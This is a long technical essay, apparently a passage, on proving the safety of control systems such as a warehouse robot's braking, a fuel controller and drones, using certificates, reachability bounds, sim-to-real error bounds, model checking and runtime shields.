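Kapinski and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that the ratio stays within 10% of the target, for a much simpler model. The model has four state variables (the quantities that describe its condition at any moment), a perfect sensor, a fixed throttle and a fixed engine speed. It leaves out the time exhaust gas takes to reach the sensor, and the proof covers only starts close to equilibrium. Because the throttle is fixed, the proof doesn't cover a driver pressing the accelerator, though an engineer who heard only that the fuel controller had been "verified to 10%" could easily assume it does.

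### How traces suggest a certificate

The 10% proof rests on a certificate, a function of the system's state whose checked conditions imply safety. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which works like height in a bowl. If a marble always rolls downhill, it ends up at the bottom, and nobody needs to calculate its path. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x), with an equilibrium at zero, a Lyapunov function V must satisfy

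- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere except at zero.

The product ∇V(x)·f(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The second condition therefore keeps V falling, and the system settles at the equilibrium.

A barrier certificate proves that the system never enters an unsafe region. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for such a function B:

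- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state;
- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state;
- ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A run starts with B at or below zero. It would have to cross the boundary where B is zero to reach an unsafe state, but B is falling there.

The warehouse robot's brakes provide a small example. Let s be the distance left to the obstacle and v the speed. During braking, s decreases at the rate v, and v decreases at the rate μg. A state is unsafe if s is negative. Suppose the engineer tries a function of the form B = av² − s, with one unknown coefficient a > 0. B is then positive in every unsafe state. The other two conditions require a ≤ s/v² when the brakes engage and, while the robot moves,

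dB/dt = v − 2aμgv < 0.

Strictly, the last inequality has to hold only where B = 0. Requiring it everywhere is simpler, because each sampled state then gives a linear inequality for a. At 1.98 m/s, the search could go as follows:

1. The simulator runs one stop with τ = 0.2 s and μ = 0.6. The trace requires a to be above 0.085 and at most 0.180. The software tries a = 0.10.
2. A solver checks all values of friction from 0.4 to 0.8 and finds that B rises at μ = 0.4. A new run with that friction requires a > 0.1274. The software tries a = 0.15.
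3. The solver finds that B is above zero at the start of braking if τ = 0.3 s. A run with that delay requires a ≤ 0.1291. The software tries a = 0.128.
4. The solver finds no violation, and the proof is complete.

At 2.0 m/s, the same runs would require a > 0.1274 and a ≤ 0.125, so no coefficient works. The search fails here because the candidate overruns, but in other cases a failed search may only mean that the engineer chose the wrong form for the function.

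Kapinski and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2014. The function is a polynomial with many unknown coefficients, and each simulated state adds a linear inequality. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives coefficients that satisfy all the inequalities so far. An optimiser then searches for states that violate the conditions. A slower solver checks the whole region only after the optimiser finds none. For the four-variable fuel controller, the search for a barrier took about 24 minutes and explored 258,078 states. The final check took another 19 minutes.

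This kind of repeated search doesn't weaken the result, because the final check covers every state. A certificate found on the thousandth attempt proves as much as one found on the first, whereas a controller that passes 299 random runs after a thousand attempts may just have been lucky.

### Checking the certificate everywhere

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use a language model to propose certificates and, where needed, the controller as well. Their software first tests each proposal on sampled states and returns any violations to the language model. Since a proposal that passes can still be wrong elsewhere, every condition then needs a proof. Many conditions go to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The solver searches for a state that violates the condition, with four possible outcomes:

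- No such state exists, so the condition is proved.
- The solver finds a violating state, which goes back to the language model as a counterexample.
- A solver called dReal finds a solution only to a slightly relaxed version of the search. This settles nothing, because the original condition may still hold.
- The solver gives no answer within 30 seconds, which also settles nothing.

Conditions that the solvers can't settle go to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. The language model writes the Lean proof and revises it after error messages, but it cannot change the statement to be proved. In one example with two state variables, solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The language model proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt.

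Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, 17 percentage points more than when the language model had a single attempt without feedback. For 22 of those 81 certificates, SMT solvers alone could not finish the proof. The remaining 24 problems are unproved, but their systems aren't necessarily unsafe.

A neural network can also serve as the certificate. Developers usually train it on sampled states, send it to a verifier, and retrain it if the verifier finds a counterexample. Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. During training, their software bounds the network's output over whole regions of states. The training loss measures how badly the network violates the three conditions, using the worst value within those bounds, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid without a separate check. They report that the method scales well with the number of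 state variables.

The bounds can include values that never occur, so a loss above zero does not disprove the certificate. The robot's barrier has the same problem. With a = 0.128 and μ = 0.4, B changes at the rate v − 1.0045v, which is always negative. But if a program bounds the two terms separately for speeds from 1.90 to 1.98 m/s, it combines the largest first term with the smallest second term and gets 1.98 − 1.91 = +0.07. To show that the rate is negative from 0.1 to 1.98 m/s, the program has to split that range into about 660 pieces, each less than half a per cent wide. An engineer would simplify the expression to −0.0045v and see immediately that it is negative. A neural network usually can't be simplified this way, and a margin this thin makes the check slow.

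### Widening a trace into a reachable set

Another approach keeps the simulated trace itself and adds a bound on how fast nearby runs can move apart. The bound, called a discrepancy function, often has the form

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ |x₁(0) − x₂(0)| · K·e^(γt),

where x₁ and x₂ are two runs and K and γ are constants. Suppose the warehouse robot enters an aisle within 0.1 m of a simulated path, with K = 1 and γ = 0.5 per second. After 2 s, the robot is within 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27 m of that path. If the simulated path stays at least 0.3 m from the shelves, one run proves that every such start is safe for 2 s.

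After 3 s, the radius is 0.45 m and the region overlaps the shelves. The robot might still be safe, because the region may include positions that it never reaches. The software can split the starting region in half and simulate a run from the centre of each half. Each half has a starting radius of 0.05 m, which grows to only 0.22 m in 3 s. This takes two runs instead of one when one quantity is uncertain, but halving the ranges of six uncertain quantities takes 64 runs.

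Whether the result is a proof depends on where the bound comes from. If the equations are known, an engineer can prove a bound from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the rate of change can differ between two nearby states. The separation between two runs then grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* warns that this estimate becomes useless even for moderately large L. With L = 5 per second, the bound on an initial separation of 0.1 m would grow to about 2,200 m in 2 s. The estimate ignores any tendency of the controller to bring runs together, so practical tools need tighter bounds.

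The tool C2E2 takes a model and a discrepancy function for it, then computes a region. If the function has been proved correct, that region contains every possible run. According to Kapinski and colleagues, C2E2 proved a limit on the error in the air-fuel ratio for a simplified version of the fuel controller.

If the simulator is a black box, there are no equations from which to prove a bound. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) estimates one from traces. For each pair of traces and each time t, it calculates the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them has grown. On a graph of these values against time, the bound is a straight line with slope γ and intercept ln K, and a linear program finds a low line above all the points.

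The software then splits the starting states into parts and widens the traces from each part. If the widened region misses all unsafe states, that part is safe. If some section of the region lies entirely inside the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the software splits the part further. On eight driving and engine problems, including overtaking and merging, this took between 21 and 217 seconds on a laptop. The software found five safe and three unsafe.

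These verdicts are correct only if the estimated bound is correct. Fan and colleagues checked their bounds on 1,000 new traces for each mode of operation. Bounds learned from more than 10 traces held at 96% of the points, and bounds learned from more than 20 held at over 99.9%. That is good accuracy for an estimate, but a bound that fails at even one point in 2,000 leaves some runs outside the region, and one of those runs could be unsafe.

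Their formula for the number of samples also gives too small a number. It requires k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) independent points for confidence 1 − δ that the bound fails at less than a fraction ε of points. For ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, k is 2,996. But the derivation assumes the line is fixed in advance, whereas the software fits two numbers, γ and ln K, to the same points. The scenario theorem for two adjustable numbers guarantees only about 80% confidence with 2,996 points, and reaching 95% takes about 4,740. Points from the same trace are also not independent, so thousands of points from a few long traces provide less evidence than the same number of independent points.

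### What stops these methods at scale

In 2016, Kapinski and colleagues rated certificate search as an academic prototype for small modules, such as one control loop around a plant with one to four state variables. They rated S-TaLiRo and Breach, which only search for failures, as able to handle complete control designs. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Cao and colleagues still class five state variables as high-dimensional. Of the published problems they collected, 29 were nominally that large, but only seven remained after they removed duplicates, disguised simple cases and problems outside their scope. They had to construct or extend 18 more.

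Even a simple model of a drone has 12 state variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients with four variables and 1,820 with twelve. The linear program can still be solved with that many unknowns, but the solver then has to check the conditions throughout a twelve-dimensional region. Simulating more runs does not solve this problem because, as Kranzlmüller and colleagues point out, the number needed to cover the region grows exponentially with the number of variables.

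Some ordinary components make the problem worse by adding state variables. Predicting a delayed signal requires its whole recent history, which in theory amounts to infinitely many state variables. A controller that learns during operation adds its own changing weights to the state.

### NASA's adaptive flight controller

One response to this problem is compositional verification, in which engineers divide a system into components, analyse each one separately and combine the results. *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) applies this method to a NASA research controller designed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. In this controller, neural networks that learn during flight adjust the commands of a conventional controller. The team used a research model from 2001 and planted no faults in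 it.

The researchers varied eight settings of the conventional controller and three learning rates across 487 simulated 10-second flights. They also checked the program generated from the model with MCP, a model checker that runs directly on C and C++ code.

| Part analysed | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 487 simulated flights | Just over half produced NaN |
| Whole system | Model checker | Out of memory in the first pass through the loop |
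| System without the networks | The same 487 flights | No NaN |
| System without the networks | Model checker | Several passes, then out of memory |
| Roll network alone, with one recorded input | Model checker | Traced the NaN to its cause |

A computer stores NaN, short for "not a number", when a calculation, such as infinity divided by infinity, has no defined result. A controller that sends NaN to an aircraft's control surfaces could make the aircraft crash.

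Fewer than 10% of simulated flights succeeded when one gain in the roll controller was between 0.54 and 0.60, although flights also failed at other values. The failures disappeared without the networks, so Thompson and colleagues suspected the network that adjusts roll. They recorded its inputs during a simulated flight until an ordinary input produced NaN, then gave that input to the model checker. The network's code passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting the value before that call eliminated the NaN results.

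The debugging succeeded, but it did not prove any part of the controller safe. The simulated flights tested the whole system, and the model checker was used to explain one failing input to one component. The fault also shows why a certificate for the equations is not enough, because the exponential of a large number is well defined mathematically but overflows in a computer.

To prove that the repaired network never produces NaN, engineers would need limits on its inputs that hold throughout every flight, including after the network has changed its own weights. Thompson and colleagues suggested abstract interpretation, which finds a set containing every value a program can compute, as a promising method for such proofs, but they did not apply it to the controller.

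## Proving safety for a model whose error bounds come from simulation

The range proof at 1.98 m/s covers every stop that follows the stopping formula, but a real robot follows the formula only approximately. An engineer can measure how large the error gets and then prove that the robot stops in time despite an error of that size. This proof assumes the measured bound is correct, so any doubt about the measurement also applies to the conclusion.

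### Bounding the gap between a model and a simulator

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The model predicts the next state f(x, u) from the current state x and the command u. The simulator's next state f̂(x, u, w) also depends on random influences w, such as sensor noise. For each component i of the state, they look for a function γᵢ with

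|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u),

where E is the average over w. The method has five steps:

1. They choose sample states so close together that every state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample state, and with each available command, they run the simulator for one time step many times and average the results.
3. An optimiser fits a function that lies above all the measured gaps by at least a margin δ₁, because an average over finitely many runs is only an estimate.
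4. They add Lε to cover the states between the samples, where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap can change, and a second margin δ₂ for the averaging error there.
5. A design program treats the simulator as the model plus an unknown disturbance no larger than γ, and searches for a controller that succeeds against every such disturbance.

The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance to limit how far an average is likely to stray. If one simulated step has a variance of at most M and each average uses n runs, the two margins fail with probabilities of at most

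β₁ = M/(δ₁²n) and β₂ = 2M/(δ₂²n).

The bound for one component then has a confidence of 1 − β₁ − β₂. For the whole state, the confidence is 1 minus the sum of every component's β terms. The bounds also depend on assumed values of L and M, which were estimated from data.

The researchers tested the method on a TurtleBot in Gazebo, averaging each result over 1,000 runs. A controller from their earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. By the zero-failure bound, its collision rate from that position in Gazebo is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

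The theorem gives 95.95% confidence, but only that the average trajectory reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. This is a much weaker guarantee than safety in every run. At 2.5 m/s, for example, the warehouse robot's average stopping distance is 1.05 m, which is within the limit, yet about 40% of its stops exceed the limit.

The 95.95% confidence figure also has problems. Chebyshev's inequality applies to one state and one command at a time, but the controller needs the bound to hold for all states and commands at once, and the proof does not account for the difference. With the variance bounds and margins printed in the paper, the formulas give a confidence of about 57%, not 95.95%. The printed gap for each position coordinate is about 0.112 per time step, eleven times as far as the robot can move in one step. No controller could guarantee progress against a disturbance that large,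 so at least one of the printed values is probably wrong. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence for the controller than the theorem is.

Even a flawless version would link the model only to the simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, and leave measurements on real machines to future work. Baxter and colleagues' physical TurtleBot had two faults that had not appeared in Gazebo, and a controller proved safe for Gazebo could have the same faults. Closing the gap between simulator and reality takes real trials, such as the 299 measured stops in front of a foam barrier.

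### Counting only the errors that lead to a violation

A gap bound can be correct and still too large to be useful. Suppose that in a detailed simulator, the warehouse robot stops up to 10 cm shorter than the formula predicts on grippy floors and up to 2 cm longer on slippery ones. An engineer who allows for the largest difference, 10 cm, must keep the formula's stopping distance below 1.00 m, which limits the speed to 1.86 m/s. But a shorter stop does no harm, so the engineer could allow for only the 2 cm, which would permit 1.96 m/s.

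In *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers for Systems*, Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) make this distinction systematically. Their metric, SPEC, uses only runs in which a controller is safe in the model but violates the specification in the system. For each such run, it takes the smallest clearance from a violation in the model. The largest of these is the margin d. If the engineer enlarges every obstacle by d and shrinks every target region by d, all of these runs violate the specification in the model too. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no smaller uniform margin would do this.

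To estimate d, they draw random situations and controllers, run the model and the system, and keep the largest clearance found. For a chance of at most ε that a new draw exceeds it, with confidence 1 − β, they use

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 2,964 runs. That is more than necessary, since the exact bound for a single adjustable parameter requires only 1,375.

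In one test, a simulated drone had to stay between 0.5 and 2.5 m above the floor, and the model's only error was in the thrust. When the model overestimated the thrust, the ordinary metric, restricted to controllers that were safe in the model, gave a margin of 0.49 m, which leaves about 1 m of usable height. SPEC gave a margin of 0.10 m, which leaves 1.8 m. When the model underestimated the thrust, SPEC gave a margin of zero, because every controller that was safe with the model's weaker thrust was also safe with the true, stronger thrust.

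In a second test, a simulated car had to stay within 0.5 m of the lane's centre. It failed in 445 of 2,964 situations where the simple model had succeeded, and the resulting margin was 0.34 m. In one failure, another car hid the right-hand lane marking, and the image software mistook the left marking for the central one. The failures had little to do with the car's motion, but the comparison still detected them because it covered the whole control loop, including the camera.

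SPEC's smaller margin applies only to the specification and the set of situations that produced it. Its guarantee is that the model passes the stricter test and the system then fails in at most 1% of all situations. If only 5% of situations pass the stricter test, up to a fifth of those could still end in failure. In both experiments, a simulator stood in for the real system.

### Model checking with estimated probabilities

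Engineers sometimes want to prove a limit on the probability that a system will fail over a whole mission. Probabilistic model checking does this for a Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A program such as PRISM computes the probability of reaching a failure state within a given number of moves. The computation is exact, but the probabilities of moving between states usually come from test runs.

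Suppose a robot's docking manoeuvre fails in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs, and a mission contains ten dockings.

| | One docking | At least one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit (95% interval) | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Observed rate | 0.30% | 3.0% |
| Upper limit | 0.87% | 8.4% |

If the mission failure probability must be below 5%, the model checker confirms that the requirement is met at the observed rate but not at the upper limit. A report that states only "verified: 3.0%" leaves out the second result. To bring the mission failure probability at the upper limit below 5%, the engineer would need about 1,700 runs in total, with no failures beyond the original three.

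The interval does not cover errors in the structure of the chain. In a Markov chain, the next move depends only on the present state. Suppose dockings fail only when condensation forms on the sensor, which happens on 1% of days, and that 30% of dockings fail on those days. The average failure rate is still 0.3%, but the probability of two or more failures in one day's ten dockings is 0.85%, not the 0.04% predicted by a chain that omits humidity. If the robot can survive one failed docking in a day but not two, the chain understates the danger by a factor of about twenty.

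Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, use model checking to adapt a controller in service. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for. Their example is an autonomous ship, modeled as moving between situations defined by the density of two types of nearby vessel and the time to the closest possible collision. Simulated tests supply the probabilities of moving between situations or into a failure, and observations at sea update them. If a requirement no longer holds, the software finds the situation that violates the requirements by the largest amount and blocks the ship from continuing through it, in practice with a crash stop. It then checks the model again and, if necessary, blocks further situations, up to a limit of four.

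The unchanged controller violated a requirement in all 20 test variants, which had random disturbances to the probabilities. The adaptation removed the violations in 14 of them. But the requirements were loose, allowing up to a 99% probability of having too little time to react, and up to a 95% probability of a near collision, within the next 50 situations. A ship with a 5% chance of a near collision in every situation would meet the near-collision requirement.

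The way the software blocks a situation also makes it easier for the method to succeed. The software replaces every move out of that situation with a move back to the same situation, so a stopped ship can't be in a collision in the chain. A real ship takes time to stop, and another vessel can still hit it afterwards. Vázquez and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and plan to test the method in a full simulation from an industrial partner. So far, the work shows that a program can recheck and change such a model within seconds, but it provides little evidence that the adapted ship is safer.

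### How confidence passes through a proof

A proof passes on the limits of its statistical premises, and the operator can calculate how they combine. Suppose the warehouse operator has these results, all from the same distribution of stops:

- In 4,603 simulated stops, the detailed simulator never exceeded the formula's distance by more than 2 cm. With 99% confidence, it does so in at most 0.1% of stops.
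- In 299 real stops, the robot never exceeded the simulator's distance by more than 6 cm. With 95% confidence, it does so in at most 1% of stops.
- At 1.88 m/s, the formula's distance is at most 1.02 m for every combination of delay and friction in the original ranges. This is a proof and has no error rate.

Since 1.02 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 1.10 m, the robot can overrun only if one of the two measured bounds fails. The probability of an overrun is therefore at most 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%, with at least 100% − 1% − 5% = 94% confidence.

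The 94% allows for an unlucky set of measurements, and it falls as premises are added. With ten premises at 95% each, the combined confidence could be as low as 50%. Raising each to 99.5% brings the combined confidence back to at least 95%, and takes less than twice as many clean runs per premise (528 instead of 299). Reducing the 1.1% is harder because most of it comes from the limited number of real stops.

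Although the proof alone covers every case in its ranges, however rare, the combined result covers only stops drawn from the same distribution of conditions as the measurements. The combined result also requires the gap at 1.88 m/s to be no larger than the 6 cm measured at 2.0 m/s.

### A fallback for broken assumptions

All of these results depend on the last of the six premises, that the tested conditions persist after release. But the conditions of a proof are explicit, so engineers can monitor them. With a delay of 0.3 s, the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least about 0.40 at 1.98 m/s, but only about 0.18 at 1.5 m/s. A monitor that detects a slippery floor could therefore return the robot to its old speed.

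This arrangement is known as the Simplex architecture. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that it was originally meant to allow safe upgrades of control systems in operation. An unverified advanced controller controls the machine most of the time. A simpler baseline controller is proven safe for a set of states called the recoverable region. Switching logic transfers control to the baseline before the advanced controller can take the machine out of that region.

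The current controller is a natural baseline for its replacement, but its clean service record is not the required proof. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming a verified baseline and a correct switch. Their method computes an initial region in advance. If the advanced controller is about to leave it, the baseline takes over, and the software tries to prove that the baseline would also have been safe from the state the advanced controller was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the region grows and the switch doesn't intervene there again. If it fails, the software searches for a sequence of commands that leads back into the region.

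The switch is a new component that needs its own tests. The JetBlue A320 probably pitched down while control was passing from one computer to another. A test of the warehouse robot should therefore force the switch to the old speed at many moments, including mid-turn and during braking.

### Whether the monitor can act in time

A fallback helps only if the monitor detects the problem while there is still time to use it. Suppose the robot reaches a wet patch, where μ = 0.3, at 1.98 m/s and an obstacle appears. With a delay of 0.3 s, the robot needs 1.26 m to stop. The monitor may detect the wheels slipping, but by then the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so returning to its old speed limit makes no difference.

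The robot has to finish slowing down while the wet patch is still more than 1.1 m away, because any closer it might need to brake on the patch. On a floor with μ = 0.4, slowing from 1.98 to 1.5 m/s takes up to 0.81 m, including the delay. A camera would therefore have to recognise the wet floor from at least 1.9 m away.

Friction is hard to measure directly because braking shows only that the floor provides at least as much grip as the wheels used. Gentle braking at 0.2g shows that μ is at least 0.2. To confirm that μ is at least 0.40, the robot has to brake at 0.40g (3.9 m/s²), which is close to an emergency stop. The result also applies only to the floor under the wheels, not to the floor ahead.

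Delay is easier to handle. If the brakes take up to 0.1 s to engage, a timer can trigger them whenever the software has not processed a reading within 0.2 s. The total delay then stays within the assumed 0.3 s even if the software freezes. Logging late readings would only help explain an accident afterwards.

The operator can include the monitor's misses in the failure rate. At 1.98 m/s, about 40% of stops on the wet patch overrun. If 1% of 10,000 daily stops happen there, about 40 stops a day overrun without a monitor. A monitor that slows the robot in time for 90% of them still leaves four overruns a day. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of wet patches, the operator needs 29 tests in a row without a miss.

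### Shields that learn during operation

A fixed fallback speed is unnecessarily slow if the floor is usually better than the worst case. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes shields, which check each command from an untrusted controller and replace any they can't prove safe. These shields become less restrictive as they gather measurements.

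Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e. In the simplest version, the train at position x and speed v can brake at a rate B, so it is safe as long as x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. The shield permits acceleration at a rate A for one control cycle of length T only if the train could still stop afterwards:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

If the true braking rate is unknown, the proof uses a symbol for a lower bound on it. Experts prove the formula once, before deployment, for every possible value of the bound. During operation, the shield only has to supply a number. In the same way, a single proof for the warehouse robot would give its permitted speed for any guaranteed friction:

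| Guaranteed friction | Permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.57 m/s |
| 0.3 | 1.81 m/s |
| 0.4 | 1.98 m/s |
| 0.5 | 2.12 m/s |

The bound comes from noisy measurements, so it can be wrong. Feng and colleagues give the shield a total risk budget, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses up part of it. Suppose a friction measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a risk of one in a million, the lower bound must be 0.095 below a single reading, but only 0.024 below the average of 16 readings. When too little of the budget remains, the shield skips the update and keeps the old bound.

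The shield also enforces two rules against cherry-picking. The software that chooses and weights measurements may not access their values, since it could otherwise take 16 readings and keep the most favourable. It also may not use the same reading in more than one control cycle. The same selection problem arises when a tuning program submits the candidate that did best by chance.

Old measurements become unreliable if conditions change. For a train on a track of unknown slope, Feng and colleagues assume that the slope's effect changes by at most k per metre, so the shield widens its bound as the train moves away from each measurement. If the robot's friction could change by at most 0.1 per metre, a guaranteed minimum of 0.6 in one place would imply a minimum of 0.4 two metres away. The adaptive proof holds only if the assumed limit on change is true. The edge of a puddle would break that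 assumption, and the shield would then permit 1.98 m/s on a floor where the safe limit is 1.81 m/s.

### A supervisor on a real quadrotor

*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes a hardware test of a supervisor for an untrusted controller. A four-rotor drone had to follow a ground vehicle for one minute and stay within 0.5 m of it along each of two horizontal axes, with a stricter rule for sudden movements along one of them. The drone received a new command every 0.1 s. Before accepting the untrusted controller's command, the supervisor calculated an upper bound on the probability of violating the rules during the minute, assuming that a verified fallback took over at the next step. If the bound exceeded 1%, the supervisor used the fallback's command.

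| | Commands accepted, first axis | Commands accepted, second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random commands | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Real drone, AI controller | 2.5% | 8.0% |

In 100,000 simulated flights with random commands, the drone always broke the rules without the supervisor and never with it. On the real drone, Zhong and colleagues used an AI controller trained by reinforcement learning. It performed worse than in simulation, which they attribute to the difference between the training model and the drone. The drone left the permitted zone under this controller alone but stayed inside when the supervisor was added. The supervisor's calculation took about 4 ms on average, so it had time to act within each 0.1 s step.

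The two rows of the table describe different controllers, so the drop in acceptance does not measure the reality gap. It does show how the drone stayed safe, since the fallback issued more than 90% of the commands. The AI controller contributed little, so an operator who had released it for better performance would have gained little. The supervisor's 1% limit also relied on a drone model whose noise level came from trials on the same equipment. The paper gives no success rate for the hardware, so these flights are a demonstration and do not verify the limit.

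A drop in the acceptance rate could be a warning even if nothing has gone wrong. If a supervisor accepts 95% of a candidate's commands in the simulator but only 60% on the machine, either the simulator or the candidate needs rechecking. The rule for ending a fallback also matters because, according to *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), a shield that stays in safe mode once triggered can suppress even a capable controller. A version with a statistically calibrated deadline for recovery kept the controller 94.5% autonomous and still caught failures to recover.

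### Raising the stakes in stages

A staged release limits the harm if both the proof and the monitor are wrong. The warehouse operator could begin with the foam barrier, then let one robot work at 1.7 m/s, and raise its speed only after comparing its stops with the predictions. At 1.7 m/s, the formula gives a longest stop of 0.88 m, which leaves a margin of 22 cm. The slow build-up of brake force would add about 4 cm to every stop. The operator could see this extra distance in the logs and correct the simulator before the error caused an overrun.

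The rule for stopping the trial should use stopping distances as well as overruns. If the operator has allowed 6 cm for the gap between simulated and real stopping distances, a single stop that exceeds its simulated distance by 10 cm is reason to pause and investigate, even if the robot stopped well short of the obstacle. The operator should fix such rules before the trial, for the same reason as in a sequential test.

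Suppose one robot out of fifty makes 200 of the warehouse's 10,000 daily stops. After 15 days without an overrun, it has made 3,000 stops, which puts its probability of an overrun per stop below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. That would still allow up to ten overruns a day across the whole fleet, so the operator might next release the new speed to five robots rather than fifty. The bound also assumes independent stops, but stops by one robot in one aisle are not fully independent. If the floor stayed dry for those 15 days, the trial has not tested stops on a wet floor, so the friction monitor and the old speed setting have to stay in place after the last stage.
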